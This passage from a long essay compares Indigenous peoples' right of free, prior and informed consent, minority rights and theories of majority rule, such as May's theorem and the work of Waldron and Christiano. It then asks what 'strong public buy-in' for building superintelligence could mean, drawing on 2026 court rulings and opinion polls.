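On 16 October 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the ruling in Kebaowek's favour, as Mach (2026) reported in *UNDRIP does not automatically prevail when inconsistent with Canadian law*. Justice Wyman Webb held that the federal law of 2021 provides a framework for implementing the Declaration but does not put its articles into effect immediately. Parliament has to resolve any conflict between Canadian law and the Declaration, in consultation and cooperation with Indigenous peoples. Because it had not yet done so, he held, the commission was right to apply the existing duty to consult. Mach notes that this seems to depart from a 2024 Supreme Court decision, which said the same statute had made the Declaration part of Canadian law. By mid-November Kebaowek had turned to the Supreme Court, according to a headline collected by First Peoples Law.

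Persaud explains in *Federal Court of Appeal Ruling Dismisses the Appeal of Canadian Nuclear Laboratories* that the appeal court agreed in a separate 2026 case that the environment minister had acted unreasonably in issuing the landfill a permit under the Species at Risk Act. So far, endangered species law has been a bigger obstacle to the landfill than the law on Indigenous consent.

The other case, *Gitxaala v. British Columbia (Chief Gold Commissioner)*, concerned an online system for registering mineral claims. The Gitxaala and Ehattesaht nations objected that the province let people register claims in their territories without first consulting the nations. A lower court found that the province had a duty to consult, and in December 2025 British Columbia's Court of Appeal went further, holding that the provincial Declaration Act had brought the UN Declaration into the province's law "with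 immediate legal effect". The nations won, but the ruling did not give either of them the power to block a mine. The Supreme Court of Canada has agreed to hear the province's appeal, and lists Kebaowek First Nation among the many participants. Bennett Jones' *Supreme Court to Hear Landmark Case Involving Mineral Rights and Licensing Regimes* (2026) warns mining companies that the case raises fundamental questions about how they acquire claims.

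Politicians may settle the matter before the judges do. The previous premier, David Eby, caused outrage when he tried to change the Declaration Act, as Waters (2026) described in May in *B.C.’s DRIPA drama, explained*. His successor, Lorne Doerkson, leads a Conservative government that intends to repeal it. *Doerkson’s Mandate Letters Aim to Reverse NDP’s Actions* (MacLeod, 2026) reported in November that the instructions to the new ministers included the repeal. The attorney general, Caroline Elliott, has asked the Supreme Court to delay the *Gitxaala* hearing until after the new government's first legislative session, arguing that repeal would make the issues "moot" (Powless, 2026, *B.C. asks High Court to delay hearing DRIPA case*).

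The repeal may well face a constitutional challenge, and reporters have asked Doerkson about it. Depner (2026), in *Notwithstanding clause may be option to override First Nation legal fight*, reports that he "would consider" using the notwithstanding clause, which lets a legislature pass a law despite some of the rights in Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The clause does not apply to Aboriginal and treaty rights, which are in section 35 of the constitution, outside the Charter. A majority in the provincial legislature can repeal the Declaration Act, but it therefore cannot use the clause to avoid the constitutional duty to consult or the *Tsilhqot'in* test.

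Constitutional protection still depends on how governments apply it. The federal Parliament has been considering Bill C-39, which deals with reviews of major projects. Observers quoted in CBA National Magazine's *‘Impossible to uphold Indigenous rights’* (2026) see no sign in the bill that the duty to consult is a priority, and expect this to undermine trust and affect the decisions.

### A veto written into law

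Australia's Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act of 1976 comes closer to a true veto. Aboriginal people now own about half of the Northern Territory under this federal law. A company that wants to explore for minerals on their land normally needs the consent of the local Land Council, a public body that represents the traditional owners. The council can consent only if the owners understand the proposal and agree to it as a group. The owners can refuse without proving that the project would cause serious harm or giving a court their reasons. After a refusal, the company normally must wait five years before trying again.

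The federal government can override the veto, however, by proclaiming that the national interest requires the exploration. The Act also exempted the Ranger uranium project from the consent requirement from the start, although the land's traditional owners, the Mirarr, opposed the mine. Since the Act was amended in 1987, owners who consent to exploration can no longer refuse a mine that follows, though they can still negotiate its terms. This falls short of the UN experts' standard, under which a people should be able to consent to each phase separately.

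Traditional owners in the Northern Territory can use their veto more easily than an Indigenous people in Canada can use Aboriginal title, because they do not need to win a long lawsuit first. But a Canadian government that wants to override title holders has to satisfy a court on every part of the *Tsilhqot'in* test, while an Australian government can override the veto based on its own judgment of the national interest. The Australian Parliament could also weaken the veto by passing an ordinary law.

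British Columbia has similarly made a single mine depend on the consent of Simpcw First Nation, through an agreement signed on 15 July 2026 and described in Bennett Jones' *BC Signs DRIPA Agreement Requiring Simpcw Consent for Yellowhead Copper Project* (2026). But the province signed it under the Declaration Act, which the new government wants to repeal.

A legislative majority can therefore sometimes take back a veto that an earlier majority granted. Getting around a right that the constitution protects is much harder. A majority can still override a refusal, but it has to justify doing so under a strict test in which the majority's size is not a factor. The government could not justify the dam just by showing that nine million people wanted it and only five thousand objected.

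## Peoples, minorities and people who are outvoted

The five thousand people in the imaginary valley and the million who lose an imaginary vote on superintelligence are both minorities. The five thousand, though fewer, can claim much more under international law because they are a people. Ethnic, religious and linguistic minorities are a third kind of group, between a people and the losing side of a vote, and have legal rights of their own.

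### Minority rights and Indigenous rights

In 1999 a UN human rights sub-commission asked two of its members, Erica-Irene Daes and Asbjørn Eide, to explain how the rights of minorities differ from those of Indigenous peoples. Eide was a Norwegian human rights scholar who chaired the UN's Working Group on Minorities. Daes and Eide each wrote a separate part of *Working paper on the relationship and distinction between the rights of persons* (2000).

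In Eide's summary, minority rights make space for "pluralism in togetherness", while Indigenous rights allow "a high degree of autonomous development". Members of a minority take part in a shared society while keeping their own language, religion and culture. Indigenous rights give a people authority to make its own decisions, including whether to take part in the larger society as well. This explains why land is central to Indigenous rights but absent from the main UN text on minorities. A minority can often keep its language alive with a few schools, but Eide thought Indigenous peoples could not preserve their cultures without considerable control over land and resources.

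The two sets of rights also have different holders. A Hungarian speaker in Romania has language rights as an individual, although she needs other Hungarian speakers to make much use of them. Indigenous rights mostly belong to a people as a group. An Indigenous person can claim minority rights too, but a member of a non-Indigenous minority cannot claim the rights in the International Labour Organization's convention on Indigenous and tribal peoples.

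Daes saw internal self-determination as the main legal difference. She described it as a group's right to govern itself within a recognised area without state interference. She thought a widely dispersed group could not exercise this right in practice, which is partly why she gave so much weight to territory. When she wrote, governments were still resisting the draft article on self-determination that the General Assembly adopted in 2007.

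Eide nevertheless doubted that the line between minorities and Indigenous peoples was as clear as the UN's documents suggest, although he and Daes had done much to draw it. Critics had told the UN that its minority rights mainly reflected experience in Europe, and its Indigenous rights experience in the Americas and the Pacific. Eide thought the distinction was probably much less useful in Africa and Asia. Daes pointed out that dominant groups there may have as good a claim to be the original inhabitants as the groups they dominate. Eide also mentioned people whose needs don't follow the usual pattern. An Indigenous woman who has moved to a city, for example, may need equal treatment there as well as autonomy for her people.

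Daes found exceptions to all the usual criteria. A small group is not always vulnerable, since Afrikaners were a small ruling elite in South Africa under apartheid. Being first in a territory is a difficult test to apply to a people that an army has driven out. She therefore preferred to describe "ideal types" rather than draw a sharp boundary between Indigenous peoples and minorities. Her typical Indigenous people is original to its territory and wants to remain a distinct society there, while her typical minority has suffered exclusion or discrimination because of its ancestry, religion or language. Some groups fit both descriptions and deserve both kinds of protection.

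All these hard cases concern groups that share an ancestry, culture, language or religion. Neither author considered a group whose members share only an opinion.

### What minorities can claim

The main international text on minorities is the United Nations (1993) Minorities Declaration, which the General Assembly adopted in December 1992. Under article 2, members of minorities have the right to participate effectively in national and, where appropriate, regional decisions about their minority or the region where they live, but only "in a manner not incompatible with national legislation". Under article 5, governments should plan their policies with "due regard for the legitimate interests" of these people, but the declaration does not use the word "consent".

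The *Commentary of the Working Group on Minorities to the United Nations Declaration* (2005), the official explanation of the UN declaration on minority rights, acknowledges that minorities are by definition too small to determine the outcome in a majoritarian democracy. It says they should at least have their opinions "heard and fully taken into account" before a government makes a decision that concerns them. Their representatives should be involved from the beginning, since there is little room for compromise by the end. The working group recommends autonomy in some cases but does not consider it a duty. A government that consults minorities early, takes their objections seriously and still goes ahead has probably complied with the declaration.

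The Minorities Declaration does not define a minority. *A new interpretation of the term 'indigenous people'* (Fresa, 2000) quotes a common definition by the UN rapporteur Francesco Capotorti, who describes a minority as a smaller, non-dominant group whose members have distinctive ethnic, religious or linguistic characteristics and feel some solidarity in preserving them. Losing an election does not make a party a minority under this definition.

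Even a group that is outnumbered where it lives may not qualify as a minority. Fresa describes a complaint from English speakers in Quebec, where the law forbade them to advertise in English. The UN Human Rights Committee held that they were not a linguistic minority, because English speakers are not a minority in Canada as a whole. Four of its members thought this interpretation was too narrow.

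### Consent without self-determination

The same committee later found a consent requirement in minority rights. The committee, a body of independent experts separate from the UN Human Rights Council, monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 27 of the covenant protects the right of people in ethnic, religious or linguistic minorities to enjoy their culture together. Like the Minorities Declaration, Article 27 does not mention consent.

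The UN Human Rights Committee considered the case, *Poma Poma v. Peru*, in *Communication No. 1457/2006* (2009). Ángela Poma Poma and her children raised alpacas and llamas on a farm of more than 350 hectares, 4,000 metres up in the Andes. Her community descends from the Aymara, an Indigenous people. Peru diverted a river away from the farm in the 1950s and began drilling wells upstream in the 1970s. In the 1990s it drilled twelve more for a project to supply water to the coastal city of Tacna. By her account, 10,000 hectares of Aymara pasture deteriorated and thousands of animals died. Peru did not dispute this. It argued that the wells were legal and that its water law gave priority to the public's drinking water.

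Poma Poma complained, among other things, that Peru had violated the right to self-determination. The committee would not consider this, because its complaints procedure is only for individual rights. It examined her case under article 27 instead and found in her favour. It held that states may promote economic development, but that if a measure substantially interferes with "the culturally significant economic activities of a minority or indigenous community", the members must be able to participate in the decision and must continue to benefit from their traditional economy. Effective participation requires "not mere consultation but the free, prior and informed consent" of the community's members, and Peru had not even consulted them. The measure must also be proportionate, so that it does not endanger the community's survival.

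The phrase "minority or indigenous community" suggests that a non-Indigenous minority could make the same claim. For example, fishing villages that speak a minority language might argue that a new port needs their consent because it would destroy their fishing grounds. But the case concerned an Indigenous community, and the committee relied on its earlier remarks about the special importance of land to Indigenous cultures. *Recognition of Indigenous Peoples* (Barume 2025) cites a later case against Paraguay in which the committee repeated the requirement, again for an Indigenous community. The committee's decisions are also not binding in the way a court judgment is.

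Even on the broader reading, *Poma Poma* protects a community's way of life from serious damage, but it does not require a minority's consent to every policy that most of its members dislike.

### The dispute over "local communities"

UN bodies that deal with Indigenous rights oppose extending those rights to other groups by default. Much of the argument is about the phrase "Indigenous Peoples and local communities", which environmental organisations often shorten to IPLC. The *Outcome Document* (2024), which the UN's three Indigenous bodies wrote at a meeting in Rome, traces the pairing to 1992 environmental agreements, including the Convention on Biological Diversity. "Local communities" has no settled meaning in human rights law, so it could include almost any village near a forest.

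The same three bodies (the special rapporteur, the Expert Mechanism that wrote the 2018 study on consent, and the Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues) had already objected in July 2023, in the United Nations' *Joint Statement by the UN Mechanisms of Indigenous Peoples* (2023). They urged UN agencies to stop "conflating, associating, combining, or equating" Indigenous peoples with minorities, vulnerable groups or local communities, and asked the parties to environmental treaties to drop the combined phrase. Denmark (2024), speaking with Greenland on behalf of a group of countries, raised the same concern at the UN.

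Barume, the current special rapporteur, gives several reasons for treating Indigenous peoples and local communities separately. He regards Indigenous rights as a remedy for particular wrongs, so he sees no sense in extending them to people who have not suffered those wrongs. He adds that local communities are sometimes the ones who took the land. In parts of Africa and Asia, farmers have displaced neighbouring hunters and herders whose way of life they consider backward. Cameroon's human rights institution told him about a community forest scheme that put Indigenous peoples and local communities under the same rules. The Indigenous peoples did not benefit, because the local communities dominated its management.

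Barume also worries that Indigenous peoples could end up with the weaker rights of local communities. Environmental treaties offer these communities participation and a share of the benefits, often subject to national law, but no right of consent. A government that treats the two groups as one category can give both the lesser protection, and Barume suspects that some states support combining them for this reason.

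The argument from past wrongs is probably the weakest of these, because the right continues after the wrong has been repaired. The Inter-American Court has also required consent from the Saramaka, a tribal people who are not Indigenous to Suriname. But the Saramaka had their own territory and a distinct society, and Barume objects to extending Indigenous rights wholesale. The Cameroonian scheme is a better warning against extending free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) to the general public, because the public includes the neighbours, voters and consumers from whom Indigenous peoples often need protection.

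### Dissent within a people

In *Poma Poma*, the UN Human Rights Committee referred to the consent of "the members of the community", which leaves it unclear whether they consent together or one by one. According to the 2018 UN Human Rights Council study, only the people as a whole holds the right. It notes that the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples carefully distinguishes "peoples" from "individuals" and does not mention individuals in any of its provisions on free, prior and informed consent.

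Suppose the valley people's assembly accepts the dam in exchange for new land, although two-fifths of the members object. If the assembly followed the people's own laws and the process was free, prior and informed, the people has consented. The objectors have no right of their own to FPIC and will have to move with everyone else.

This may seem harsh, but if any one member could decide for the whole people, one person could stop a clinic that all the others wanted, or a mining company could go from house to house until somebody signed. The study warns that individualising FPIC would frustrate its purpose, and describes collective rights as a "bulwark" against forced assimilation.

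The study says that a people should listen to its own members. Women, young people and people with disabilities should have representation, and the written record of an agreement should include "diverging opinions and conditional views". Any consent has to meet international human rights standards. But when a proposal divides a people, the study leaves that people to settle the disagreement through its own laws and institutions. This assumes that those institutions are sound, but colonial governments weakened or replaced many of them, and the study itself says that it can be hard to identify a people's legitimate representatives.

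Dissenting members can still complain as individuals under article 27, but they may lose. In *Mahuika v. New Zealand* (2000), a group of Māori objected to a settlement that ended Māori claims to commercial fishing in return for fishing quota and half of a large fishing company. The UN Human Rights Committee found no violation, partly because the government had consulted widely and the settlement had broad Māori support.

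A citizen who loses a national vote on superintelligence is in much the same position as the valley's two-fifths. Both belong to a larger group that has made a decision, and FPIC gives neither a right to refuse it.

### Losing a vote and being harmed by it

People who are outvoted often say that the majority has tyrannised them. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) thought that most such claims were confused. His main aim was to show that courts should not be able to strike down laws in reasonably healthy democracies, so he had to address the fear that majorities would oppress minorities.

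He distinguished an outvoted minority from an affected minority. The first, which he called a "decisional minority", consists of those who voted for the losing side. The second, a "topical minority", consists of those whose rights are at stake in the decision, whichever way they voted.

The people who lose a vote are sometimes the same people whose rights are at stake. When white legislators vote for white privilege and Black legislators vote against it, those who lose the vote also lose their rights. Waldron thought this was the kind of case that should make people worry about the tyranny of the majority. But the two groups often differ. Many women oppose abortion rights and many men support them, and both Black and white Americans disagree among themselves about affirmative action.

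Someone who loses a vote about rights and calls it tyranny therefore has to show that the decision was wrong about the rights of the people it affects, and that she is one of them. If the majority properly considered her interests along with everyone else's, she has no complaint merely because it rejected her opinion. Being affected is not enough by itself, because people can be mistaken about what rights they have. Waldron mentions people who smoke peyote as a sacrament and think it tyrannical to subject them to general drug laws. They may be right, but their belief doesn't prove it.

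His argument assumes that elections and legislatures work fairly well and that most citizens take other people's rights seriously. He accepted that some minorities may need special protection where these assumptions fail. He borrowed the phrase "discrete and insular minorities" from a 1938 US Supreme Court footnote about prejudice against such groups. On his reading, a minority is insular if its members share too few interests with outsiders to form coalitions with them. A group does not qualify just because it often loses, and he gave the example of Bolsheviks in the United States, who he said always lose but do not deserve special treatment.

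The distinction is harder to apply to superintelligence. If the worst fears of those who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* are correct, building it would endanger everyone, including the people who voted for it, so there would be no affected minority. Opponents could accuse the majority of making a catastrophic mistake, but not of sacrificing them for its own benefit. If instead the gains went mainly to shareholders while everybody bore the risk, the people without shares would be an affected group, but they might well be a majority.

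### Losing nearly every vote

Thomas Christiano, another political philosopher, is more concerned than Waldron about people who always lose. His theory rests on public equality, the principle that institutions should treat people as equals in a way they can see for themselves. He explains in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* that a democratic assembly achieves this by giving everyone an equal say. The same principle limits what the assembly may do. If it took the vote away from some citizens, for example, it would undermine the source of its own authority.

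In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the book he was defending, Christiano argued that a persistent minority poses a similar problem. A persistent minority is a group that loses nearly every vote over a long period because its interests differ from the majority's. Each member has one vote, like everyone else, but if the country divides into blocs whose members vote together on almost everything, the smaller bloc's votes rarely change the outcome.

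Even a majority that tries to treat the minority well may do so according to its own idea of what is good for them. Over the years, the schools, public holidays, property laws and towns all come to suit the majority, and the minority has to live in a society that others have arranged. Christiano thinks people have a basic interest in feeling at home in their society and in correcting other people's misconceptions about what they need. If the same group's interests lose out every time, everyone can see that its members do not count as equals, and the democracy then has less authority over them.

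If a voter has a 40 percent chance of losing each of twenty unrelated votes, the chance of losing all twenty is about one in 90 million, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation for such a record.

Abizadeh goes further in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, arguing that the majoritarian idea of democracy conflicts with political equality because it leaves out the power a group gets from its numbers, and so cannot explain the inequality that persistent minorities face. If he is right, federalism and other limits on national majorities are not automatically undemocratic.

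Many Indigenous peoples are persistent minorities, but their right to free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) does not come from that status. Christiano's argument about persistent minorities is an objection to political systems in which a group never wins, and it could be met by letting the group win more often. It therefore does not justify giving the group a veto over any particular decision.

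Losing a single vote does not make people a persistent minority under Christiano's definition, however important the issue. Someone who loses the vote on superintelligence may have been on the winning side about taxes, schools and health care. This is a weakness of the theory, at least for this purpose, because one decision might shape a society more than the previous hundred. Christiano's reasons for caring about persistent minorities, such as the interest in feeling at home in the world, could apply to a decision of that size, even though his definition does not.

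### Five groups

Suppose a country votes to let a company build superintelligence. The first four groups in the table have some reason to object. The fifth group lives in a country that has voted to keep a ban.

| Group | A people in law? | A minority in law? | Outvoted? | Particularly affected? | Persistent minority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous nation | Yes | Usually | Depends on its members' votes | If the effects on it are distinctive | Often |
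| Religious community that rejects AI | No | Yes | Yes | If it cannot avoid AI | Possibly |
| Workers facing replacement | No | No | Some of them | Yes | Unlikely |
| Scattered opponents | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Supporters of superintelligence under a ban | No | No | Yes | Some of them | No |

Most members of the Indigenous nation may have voted for superintelligence as citizens, but their votes would not count as the nation's consent, because the nation has to decide through its own institutions. If the company wanted to build a data centre on the nation's land, the nation would have the same rights it has over a mine or a dam. It is much less clear that the nation has a special claim about a risk it shares with everyone else.

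The religious community might be 40,000 farmers who believe it is wrong to make or obey a thinking machine. Its members have freedom of religion as individuals, and *The Limits of Democratic Authority* (Ten 2011) notes that freedom of conscience is one of the rights Christiano derives from public equality. They could reasonably ask for schools without AI tutors and a human clerk at the tax office. The UN Working Group on Minorities raises the possibility that a purely religious minority has special rights only over its religious practice, although the Minorities Declaration does not make this distinction. If farming is part of the farmers' culture and automated farms threaten to take all the water, they might try to rely on *Poma Poma*.

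None of this would let them stop the rest of the country from building superintelligence, just as a pacifist church cannot disband the army. They are protected mostly by exemptions, which are useful only if people can still live without the technology. That might not be possible if a superintelligence ran the economy.

Translators who expect to lose their jobs are an affected minority, whether they voted for superintelligence or against it. They are not an ethnic, religious or linguistic minority, so the Minorities Declaration does not cover them. They can demand that the government take their losses seriously, for example by paying for retraining or giving them a share of the gains. They are also not insular in Waldron's sense, because they can form coalitions with accountants, programmers and others in a similar position. A system that outperformed all humans on essentially all cognitive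 tasks could threaten so many jobs that the workers at risk would be a majority, but they would have to recognise the threat in time to vote against it.

The scattered opponents have the weakest claim as a group. Fresa quotes another UN rapporteur, Aureliu Cristescu, who suggested that a people has a clear identity and a relationship with a territory, and the opponents have neither. They also have no common institution that could give or refuse consent for them, and a campaign organisation cannot appoint itself to do so. They keep the ordinary rights to speak, organise and try to win the next vote. Their best argument is that superintelligence might kill everyone and that nobody could undo the mistake. The strength of this argument does not depend on their being a minority or on how many people make it.

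People who want superintelligence built are also an outvoted minority if a ban prevails, unless lifting the ban takes more than a simple majority. If "strong public buy-in" meant 60 percent and 55 percent were in favour, the losing side would be the majority. Some supporters may also have more at stake than others. A patient with an incurable disease might hope that superintelligence would find a treatment, and could die while the ban was in force.

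A rule that every losing side gets its way cannot satisfy both this patient and the opponents, because a country must either build superintelligence or not. FPIC mostly avoids this problem because it is a right to refuse. The valley people can refuse a dam, but they cannot use FPIC to make the government build one. Anyone who wants to give opponents a similar right would have to explain why exposing them to a danger is worse than denying the patient a possible cure.

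## What majority approval can justify

Some people will lose out no matter what a country decides about superintelligence. Democracies usually let the larger side win. The case for this is good, and partly mathematical, but it depends on assumptions about what voters stand to gain or lose and who gets to vote.

### Why the larger side should win

Suppose 100 people vote on a proposal. Under majority rule, every vote counts the same, whoever casts it and whichever way it goes. If 40 people could block the other 60, a vote against the proposal would count more than a vote for it. Waldron defended majority rule on roughly the ground that it gives each person's opinion as much weight as it can have when everyone's opinion counts equally. A coin toss would also treat the 100 people as equals, but their opinions would have no effect on the result.

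In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May turned part of this argument into a theorem. He considered choices between two options and set four conditions for a voting rule:

- It always produces a result, even if that is a tie.
- It treats voters alike, so the result stays the same if two people swap ballots.
- It treats the options alike, so the result reverses if everyone reverses their vote.
- It responds to changes of mind. If an option is tied or ahead and one voter moves towards it, that option wins.

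May proved that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. The reasoning is simple if nobody abstains. Because the rule treats voters alike, only the totals matter. If 100 voters split evenly, reversing every ballot leaves the totals unchanged, so a rule that treats the options alike must produce a tie. If one person then switches to building, building must win by 51 to 49, and further switches in the same direction cannot undo the win.

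If the "strong" support that the *Statement on Superintelligence* requires for lifting the ban means more than a bare majority, the ban is easier to keep than to lift, and the two options are not treated alike. May's theorem assumes that they are and supports only a bare majority, so a higher threshold needs a separate reason for favouring the ban.

In 1969, the political scientist Douglas Rae imagined a person who wants to get her way as often as possible and has to choose a voting rule before she knows what the votes will be about. Rae argued that she should choose majority rule, and Michael Taylor proved it the same year.

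Majority rule can give voters their way more often than a unanimity requirement does. Suppose three voters are each equally likely to vote yes or no, whatever the others do. Under majority rule, a voter loses only if both of the others disagree with her, so she gets her way 75 percent of the time. If proposals need unanimous support, she always gets her way when she votes no, but only a quarter of the time when she votes yes, which averages 62.5 percent.

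The Rae-Taylor theorem assumes that people vote independently, which fails for the persistent minorities that worry Christiano. It also assumes that a voter minds just as much when a proposal she likes fails as when one she dislikes passes. The theorem concerns how often she gets her way across many votes, so it offers little comfort to someone who cares more about superintelligence than about everything else she will ever vote on.

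### When the losers lose more

Neither theorem accounts for how much anyone gains or loses. Suppose 60 people would each gain 1 unit from a proposal and the other 40 would each lose 3. The proposal passes by 60 votes to 40, but the winners gain 60 in total and the losers lose 120, so the group is worse off by 60. Even if the winners handed over everything they had gained, they could not fully compensate the losers.

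If each loser lost only 1, the total would rise by 20. When stakes are equal, majority rule always produces the larger total, because the side with more votes also has more to gain. The threshold has to change if stakes are unequal. If every supporter gains 1 and every opponent loses *k*, a proposal raises the total only when the share in favour is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). This threshold is one half when *k* is 1, three quarters when *k* is 3, and 95 percent when *k* is 19.

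This gives campaigners a reason to demand a supermajority only if opponents have more to lose than supporters have to gain. A patient who will die without a cure that superintelligence might find could argue that *k*, the ratio of an opponent's average loss to a supporter's average gain, is less than 1. If *k* were one third, total gains would exceed total losses whenever more than 25 percent were in favour, so supporters ought to win even if they were a minority of that size.

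Adding up gains and losses also does little to protect very small groups. If the nine million people who want the imaginary dam each gained one unit of benefit from it, the five thousand in the valley would each have to lose more than 1,800 units to outweigh those gains. Under free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), they can refuse without showing that their losses are that large.

If superintelligence endangers everybody equally, two voters may have exactly the same stake and disagree only because one puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent and the other at 20 percent. A vote would then mostly count opinions about a fact, and there is no particular reason to think the more popular estimate is better. The Statement sensibly leaves the question of safety to scientists. The public would still have to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and whether it wants the technology at all.

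In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Robert Dahl, another political scientist, asked whether majority rule still makes sense when most people mildly prefer one option and a minority strongly prefers the other. Dahl took the problem seriously but doubted that any constitutional rule could solve it. The US Senate, for instance, gives every state two seats. That protects people in small states, whether or not they feel strongly, and does nothing for a passionate minority scattered across large ones.

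A rule that gave extra weight to strong feelings would also reward people for exaggerating them. And strong feelings are a poor guide to who will be harmed. A translator may be relaxed about a system that is going to take her job, while someone with a secure pension regularly protests against it. A poll that records only yes or no identifies neither Dahl's intense minority, the people who care a lot, nor Waldron's affected minority, the people with a lot at stake.

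### What "strong public buy-in" could mean

The Future of Life Institute set no threshold, so the phrase could mean at least four things, some much stricter than others.

The least demanding form of majority approval is a bare majority in an opinion poll. Polls are cheap and anyone can repeat them, but many respondents have thought about the question for only a few seconds, and 51 percent in a sample of 1,000 could easily be 48 percent in the country. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, an interview with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, notes that polling gives only "broad indicators" of what people think of different proposals.

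A supermajority, of perhaps 60 or 67 percent, would be harder to reach by accident. The best reason to require one is probably that a country can correct a mistaken ban by voting again next year, but may never get another vote if it mistakenly builds a superintelligence and loses control of it. This argument doesn't require anyone to measure *k*. Delay also does some irreversible harm, however, because patients die in the meantime.

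A referendum would give everyone a formal say and some warning that their answer mattered. In 1978 Austrians voted on whether to open a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. About 50.5 percent voted no, and the station never opened. So a public can stop a technology very late, and by a tiny margin. Referendums are worse at establishing what voters have agreed to. In 2016, 51.9 percent of British voters chose to leave the European Union, and politicians then spent years arguing about what kind of departure that meant. A vote on whether to build superintelligence would have the same defect unless voters knew who would build it, under what controls, and who would get the money.

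On the most demanding reading, majority approval requires informed deliberation. In a citizens' assembly, organisers select ordinary people by lot, and the members hear evidence and argue with each other before making recommendations. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) mentions almost 600 local and national examples, including Irish assemblies on marriage equality and abortion that led to successful referendums. Ireland's combination is attractive because it pairs a tiny, well-informed assembly with a vote by the much larger but less informed electorate.

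Deliberation can still leave out the question of whether to build superintelligence. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes a national council of 100 representative people who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three "constitutions", or sets of principles for AI, from a pool that came partly from the leading AI companies. Experts from government and industry would compile the training materials. The council's members would understand AI far better than most poll respondents, but they would have no power to decide against building it, and they would have learned much of what they knew from people with an interest in that decision.

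*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests other tasks for an assembly. It could set limits before an emergency on what officials may do during one, or judge afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. Neither task amounts to approving superintelligence, but either could matter a great deal once somebody had built it.

### What people have told pollsters

The institute's own poll surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. If scientists declared superintelligence safe, some of the 64 percent would want it and others would still oppose it. The figure is therefore better evidence of support for the Statement's first condition than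 for the second.

Pollsters have asked about AI many times since, usually about how fast it is moving. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026.

| Pollster | Dates and sample | Question | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October, 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly | 82% | 59% |
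| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough, or about right? | 64% too fast | 76% | 54% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Should US companies stop or slow down powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, keep the current pace, or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down | Not published | Not published |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down | 68% stop or slow down | 41% stop or slow down |
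| Fox News | 23–26 January, 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI in the US moving too quickly, too slowly, or about right? | 59% too quickly | 64% | 54% |

The wording of a question seems to affect the result a lot. Quinnipiac and CBS interviewed people about a week apart, yet 77 percent wanted to stop or slow down in one poll and 55 percent in the other. The margins of error, 3.5 and 2.5 points, are too small to explain the gap. Much of it is probably because Quinnipiac's question mentioned safety evaluation and CBS's did not. If mentioning safety evaluation can change the answers of 20 percent of the public, whoever words the ballot question has a lot of power over the result.

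May's theorem no longer applies when there are more than two options, as in Quinnipiac's poll, where no answer won a majority. If people who chose "stop" would rather slow down than carry on, and people who chose the current pace or faster would rather slow down than stop, then slowing down beats stopping by 66 percent to 30 and beats the current pace by 77 percent to 19. Campaigners for and against a ban can then each cite a majority, of 77 and 66 percent respectively.

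None of these five questions mentioned superintelligence. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette did ask about it in a late September 2026 survey of 1,000 registered US voters, defining superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent opposed companies building it and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The question was about companies, so some of the 58 percent might accept a government project.

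There is less evidence from other countries, and it is older. In January 2025 YouGov polled British adults for the campaign group ControlAI, and 60 percent favoured a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. That spring the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned than excited, 16 percent were more excited than concerned, and most of the rest felt both equally. About half of Americans were mainly concerned, but only 16 percent of South Koreans were. Pew did not ask about superintelligence, so its survey mainly shows that American opinion is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere.

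If the Bryson Gillette figures held in a referendum, the people who want superintelligence would be outvoted. They may be numerous, since 44 percent in the CBS poll wanted AI research to continue at its current pace or faster. But they are getting their way for now. Hendrix reports that the Trump administration has rejected calls for a slowdown. So at present it is the majority who most need a rule of majority approval, and they can defend it by appealing to ordinary democratic equality.

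### Which public should count

Majority rule cannot settle who belongs to the electorate, because somebody would first have to decide who could vote on that question. Usually this hardly matters, because countries already have electoral rolls and most laws mainly affect the people on them.

A country's voters can reject a technology and still be exposed to its risks from abroad. Austrians voted to keep their Zwentendorf nuclear plant closed, but they had no vote on Temelín, a nuclear power station that the Czech Republic started up near the Austrian border in 2000 despite loud Austrian protests. An accident there could still harm them. A superintelligence that escaped human control would presumably not be confined by national borders either.

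If Americans alone decided, a bare majority would be roughly 2 percent of humanity. The 96 percent of people who live elsewhere would share the danger without a vote. The argument from equality is that people who have to live with a common decision should have an equal say in it. Everyone in the world would have to live with this one, so it is hard to see how the argument could justify letting only Americans decide.

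A world vote could pass a proposal even if most countries voted against it. India and China together have more than a third of the world's people, so their support and a modest share of everyone else's would be enough. There is no world electoral roll, and many governments would not let their citizens vote freely. Even if a world majority approved, every country that had refused would still be exposed to the result. Waiting for every country to agree would give each government a veto, including the least democratic ones.

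National publics have a practical advantage because they can vote out a government. An American majority could make Congress restrict American companies, but it would have no power over Chinese companies, and fear of China is the usual argument against restriction. Hendrix quotes President Trump telling reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins".

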